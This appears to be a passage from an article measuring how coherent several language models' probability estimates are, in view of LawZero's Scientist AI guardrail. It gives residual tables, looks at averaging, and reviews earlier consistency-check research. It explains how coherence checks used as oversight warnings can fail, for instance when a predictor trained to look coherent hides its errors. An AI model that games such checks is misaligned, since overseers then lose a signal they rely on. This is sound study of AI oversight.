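| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.62 |
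| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 0.40 |

The persistent part is a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the mean residual. This happens for DeepSeek, which was almost exact on most questions but far off on a few.

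A residual of 0.37 log-odds changes the odds by a factor of about 1.45, which moves a probability near 50% by about nine percentage points. That would be a serious error for a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 log-odds. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's incoherence, because most of it came from wording, but much of Gemini's would remain. A fixed correction wouldn't help much either, because the persistent gaps mostly varied from question to question.

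Depending on the model, answers with a residual above 0.5 had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as answers with a residual of at most 0.1. Part of this link is automatic, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But the residual doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers differed widely, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the average over circumstances was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

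Scientist AI relies on averaging to improve the Predictor's answers, but across all questions, the average over circumstances was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. None of these models had the training that LawZero proposes, so a purpose-built Predictor might gain more from averaging. Potash also kept the true probabilities of the events and circumstances between 10% and 90%, so the results don't show how coherent the models are about rare harms.

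Researchers had already checked models for consistency when the right answer was unknown. Potash recounts that Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed such checks in 2023 for models that outperform people, and that Daniel Paleka and colleagues later scored AI forecasters by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from contradictions in their forecasts. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models also break simpler consistency rules, in ways that resemble people's errors.

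A forecaster can pass every such check and still be wrong. For example, the generator that missed theory C gives coherent probabilities of 81% for A, 19% for B and 2.7% for harm. Training a predictor to be coherent would also make the checks less useful as a warning, because the gaps could shrink without the answers becoming more accurate. The overseer would discover that theory C is missing only if someone proposed it or the tests produced enough warnings to show that neither A nor B fits.
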